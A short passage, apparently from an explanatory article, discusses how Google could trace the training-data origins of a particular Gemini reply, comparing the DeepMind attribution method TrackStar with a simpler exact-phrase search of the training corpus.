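Google is in a much better position to trace Gemini's reply. Chang and colleagues developed TrackStar at Google DeepMind and released their paper in October 2024, a month before the reply. TrackStar would be harder to apply to Gemini than to their 8-billion-parameter model, because it would have to handle a post-trained assistant and probably a much larger corpus. Searching the training data for the reply's exact phrases would be far easier.
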